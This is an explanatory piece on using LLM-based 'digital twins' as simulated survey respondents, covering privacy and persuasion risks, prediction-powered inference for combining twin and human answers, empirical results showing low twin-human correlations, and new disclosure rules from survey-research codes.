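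The Insights Association, which represents American market researchers, warns in *Code in Action* that using old survey answers to build simulated respondents may be a material change from the purpose people agreed to. Another of its guides, *IA's Code In Action*, recommends anonymising data before giving it to an AI system. Anonymising helps, but a long record can identify someone without a name. Eight billion is less than 2³³, so 33 yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell everyone on earth apart if the answers were unrelated and evenly split. Real answers are often related, so it would take more, but the records behind digital twins contain hundreds of answers.

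Wrong inferences can also harm people. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 hold an unpopular view, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the people who hold it and 90% of those who don't. It will flag 45 people who hold the view and 95 who don't. An employer or government that trusted the 90% figure would misjudge about two thirds of the people flagged.

Accurate profiles could also make persuasion more effective, because a campaign could test hundreds of messages on A's twin and send A only the best one. Suppose the effects of 100 possible messages on A follow a bell curve, and the twin's predictions correlate with those effects at r. The message the twin ranks highest will then be, on average, about 2.5 × r standard deviations more effective than a typical message. That is 0.5 standard deviations at r = 0.2 and 1.5 at r = 0.6.

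No study described so far measured this correlation for individuals. Models predict fairly well which messages work best on average, and part of any advantage would come from messages that work on everybody. Whether the result is harmful also depends on the purpose, because the same method could find the reminder most likely to make a patient take medicine or the advertisement most likely to make that patient buy something useless.

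Finally, organisations may stop asking people at all. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson cite an argument that once prediction costs little, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly expensive. A person who is asked a question can think about it, change their mind or refuse to answer, but a twin built from their record will usually produce an answer, even to questions they would have declined.

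In an ordinary poll with a random sample, nearly everyone has some chance of being asked, even though pollsters never contact most of the people they draw conclusions about. The people researchers would most like to simulate may also be the hardest to simulate well. Rothschild and colleagues expect that synthetic responses are likely to be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach.

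### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Researchers can safely draw conclusions from simulated people alone only if the model reproduces human answers in that study without error. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric study, therefore recommends surveying at least some real people and using simulations to amplify their answers. In a survey for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, people predicted the outcomes of five experiments more accurately for humans than for twins, so researchers may not be able to rely on intuition to tell where twins will go wrong.

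Statisticians call one such method prediction-powered inference. A researcher questions n people and generates a twin for each of them. The researcher also generates twins for N other people from the same population, who don't have to answer the question. The estimate of the population's average answer is:

estimate = w × (average of the N other twins' answers) + average over the n people of (human answer − w × own twin's answer)

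The weight w, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much the twins' answers affect the estimate. Suppose 55% of 1,000 people support a policy, while support is 68% among their twins and 70% among the twins of 100,000 other people. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 70 + (55 − 0.5 × 68) = 56%.

The twins overstate support by 13 points, but this error cancels because it affects both groups of twins, leaving the two-point difference between the groups. That difference suggests that the 1,000 people were, by chance, slightly less favourable than the population, so the method raises the human result by half of it. If w is 0, the estimate equals the human result.

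The correction is always unbiased if its assumptions hold, even when the twins are terrible. How much it improves precision depends on its variance, which has a part from each group:

variance = (variance of human answer − w × twin's answer) / n + w² × (variance of twins' answers) / N

When twins predict who answers high and who answers low, subtracting their answers removes some of the differences between people, and the first part shrinks. Let r be the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers. The best weight is then:

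best w = r × (standard deviation of human answers / standard deviation of twins' answers) / (1 + n/N)

and with that weight:

variance = (variance of human answers / n) × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

With unlimited twins, n/N is 0, so n people give as much precision as n/(1 − r²) people would without twins. The table shows this equivalent sample size for 1,000 people. The Columbia twins had an average correlation of about 0.2, and a correlation of 0.555 on the question about feeling a lack of control. The last row is hypothetical.

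| Correlation r | With 1,000 other twins | With 10,000 other twins | With unlimited twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,020 | 1,038 | 1,042 |
| 0.555 | 1,182 | 1,389 | 1,445 |
| 0.9 | 1,681 | 3,793 | 5,263 |

At the average correlation, an unlimited number of twins is worth as much as 42 extra human respondents. Pew pays its panel members about $11 a survey, so at that rate paying 42 more people would cost about $460, plus the cost of recruiting them. A researcher who has to choose between more twins and a few more people should often choose the people.

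The weight given to the twins matters too. If their answers vary as much as people's and r is 0.2, full weight (w = 1) makes an estimate from 1,000 people only as precise as one from 625 people without twins, because the twins add more noise than information.

Even a perfect model of people's lasting views would leave some variation unexplained. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, about 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable over four weeks. If r² can't exceed 0.61, a sample of 1,000 people supplemented with twins can't be more informative than about 2,600 people alone on such questions. In that case, twins could replace well over half of a human sample, but not all of it.

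In a mixed-subjects design, researchers can use these formulas before a study to decide how many people to question and how many twins to generate for a given budget. Human answers remain the standard, and the twins serve only to make the estimate more precise.

### What the correction assumes

The n people must be a random sample of the same population as the N others. If they come from an online panel with too few older people, the corrected estimates will underrepresent older people too, while appearing more precise. The n responses must also come from real people. Kennedy points out that anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, so fraudsters can use AI to complete large numbers of them for money. A researcher could then be using one model's answers to correct another's.

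Each twin must also correspond to a particular person. A model that receives only a description of the experiment will make the same prediction for everyone in a condition, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that the correction then gives the same estimate as the human data alone. The N others must be real people too, with records the researcher already has, so inventing more characters doesn't help.

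Demographic facts about a large population are cheap to collect, but simulations based on them add little to a survey. In the Columbia simulations, answers generated from demographics alone had a correlation of 0.145 with people's real answers, so combining them with 1,000 real responses gives the precision of 1,021. Including the long questionnaires added the equivalent of about 20 more people per question, but each questionnaire took almost two and a half hours to complete. Digital twins could still be worth the expense if researchers use the same records for hundreds of later questions.

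The model must not have seen the human answers used for the correction, and the researcher must use the same model and prompt for both groups of twins. The formulas also treat r and the best weight as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, usually from the same n people. Researchers also need new human answers for each new question.

The correction also applies only to the average, so a twin that was wrong about A is still wrong about A.

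### How much real twins save

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang and colleagues applied the method to 12 experiments in the *Twin-2K-500* data. An experiment compares two conditions, so the useful correlation is between twins' and people's answers within each condition. Twins can correctly predict that people spend more in condition A than in condition B without predicting which people in condition A spend more than others.

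The median correlation was 0.028. In the experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the twins showed an effect close to the real one (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in people). But the correlation was 0.003, so using the twins could barely reduce the amount of human data needed. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins showed an effect in the wrong direction. In that experiment, adding the twins' answers would make data from 1,000 people at most as informative as data from 1,072.

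The researchers then considered a study that recruited only 90% of the people it needed. For twins to make up the rest, 0.9/(1 − r²) must be at least 1, so r must be at least √0.1, or about 0.316. None of the 12 experiments had an r that high, and in 500 trials of each at its full size, the twins never made up the shortfall.

With 114 people instead of 128, the method appeared to succeed in 17.8% of trials for the best experiment. But success required a correlation of about 0.33, above the 0.260 in the full data. Most of those successes must therefore have come from samples that overestimated the correlation by chance, and a researcher with only one sample couldn't tell whether theirs was one of them.

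Poorly chosen questions might explain these results, since many of the experiments had little to do with the information in the twins' records. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more favourable case, where party membership clearly matters. Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party saw them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, which would make a sample of 1,000 people about as precise as one of 1,074. When the researchers estimated the weight from a small human sample, the twins often made the result less precise.

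Human answers were much better at correcting the models' average errors. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how far each party misjudged the other were typically 46.6 points from the original study's results, and a correction based on 500 people reduced that gap to 3.5 points. The researchers applied the correction to digital twins of different people. Those people had never answered these questions, so the result shows that the corrected estimates agree with the original study, not that they are accurate for the new group.

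### Disclosure rules and accepted uses

AAPOR changed its rules in June 2026 to address simulated respondents. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as participants, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. Anyone who includes such data must identify it and explain how they generated it. They must also disclose what AI did in the study, whether and how people checked its output, and how many humans answered. Readers of the Axios story would have learned from that last disclosure that no humans had answered.

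To protect privacy, the code also bars researchers from releasing information that someone could use to identify participants, and they must now consider what widely available AI tools can do with that information. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code. AAPOR expects other survey researchers to follow it too, but companies outside the association haven't pledged to.

The International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar publish an international code for market researchers. The 2025 edition requires researchers to tell the public when published research used synthetic data or AI, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*. The code applies to the clients who commission research as well as the agencies that carry it out, according to the ICC's *Marketing and advertising*. This matters because a client may publish a figure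 without the agency's explanation of where it came from.

Many researchers who oppose full replacement support more limited uses. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic samples with no human data especially risky, but they support using simulated answers to test a questionnaire before people see it. For example, a model can follow every route through a long questionnaire and find a question that sends some respondents back to the start. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation as a way to compare designs and decide which hypotheses to test on people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept it for pilot studies and for research that might distress participants. If the aim is only to collect varied reactions to a new product, they recommend personas based on interests or behaviour, which produced at least as much variety as personas based on race or gender.

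These uses don't require the model to represent anyone in particular. A routing error in a questionnaire is a problem no matter who is answering, and people will still answer the final version. But a simulated pretest can miss problems that depend on the respondent. If the model understands an obscure word, it will answer the question without difficulty, and the researcher may not learn that the word confuses many people until the real answers come in.
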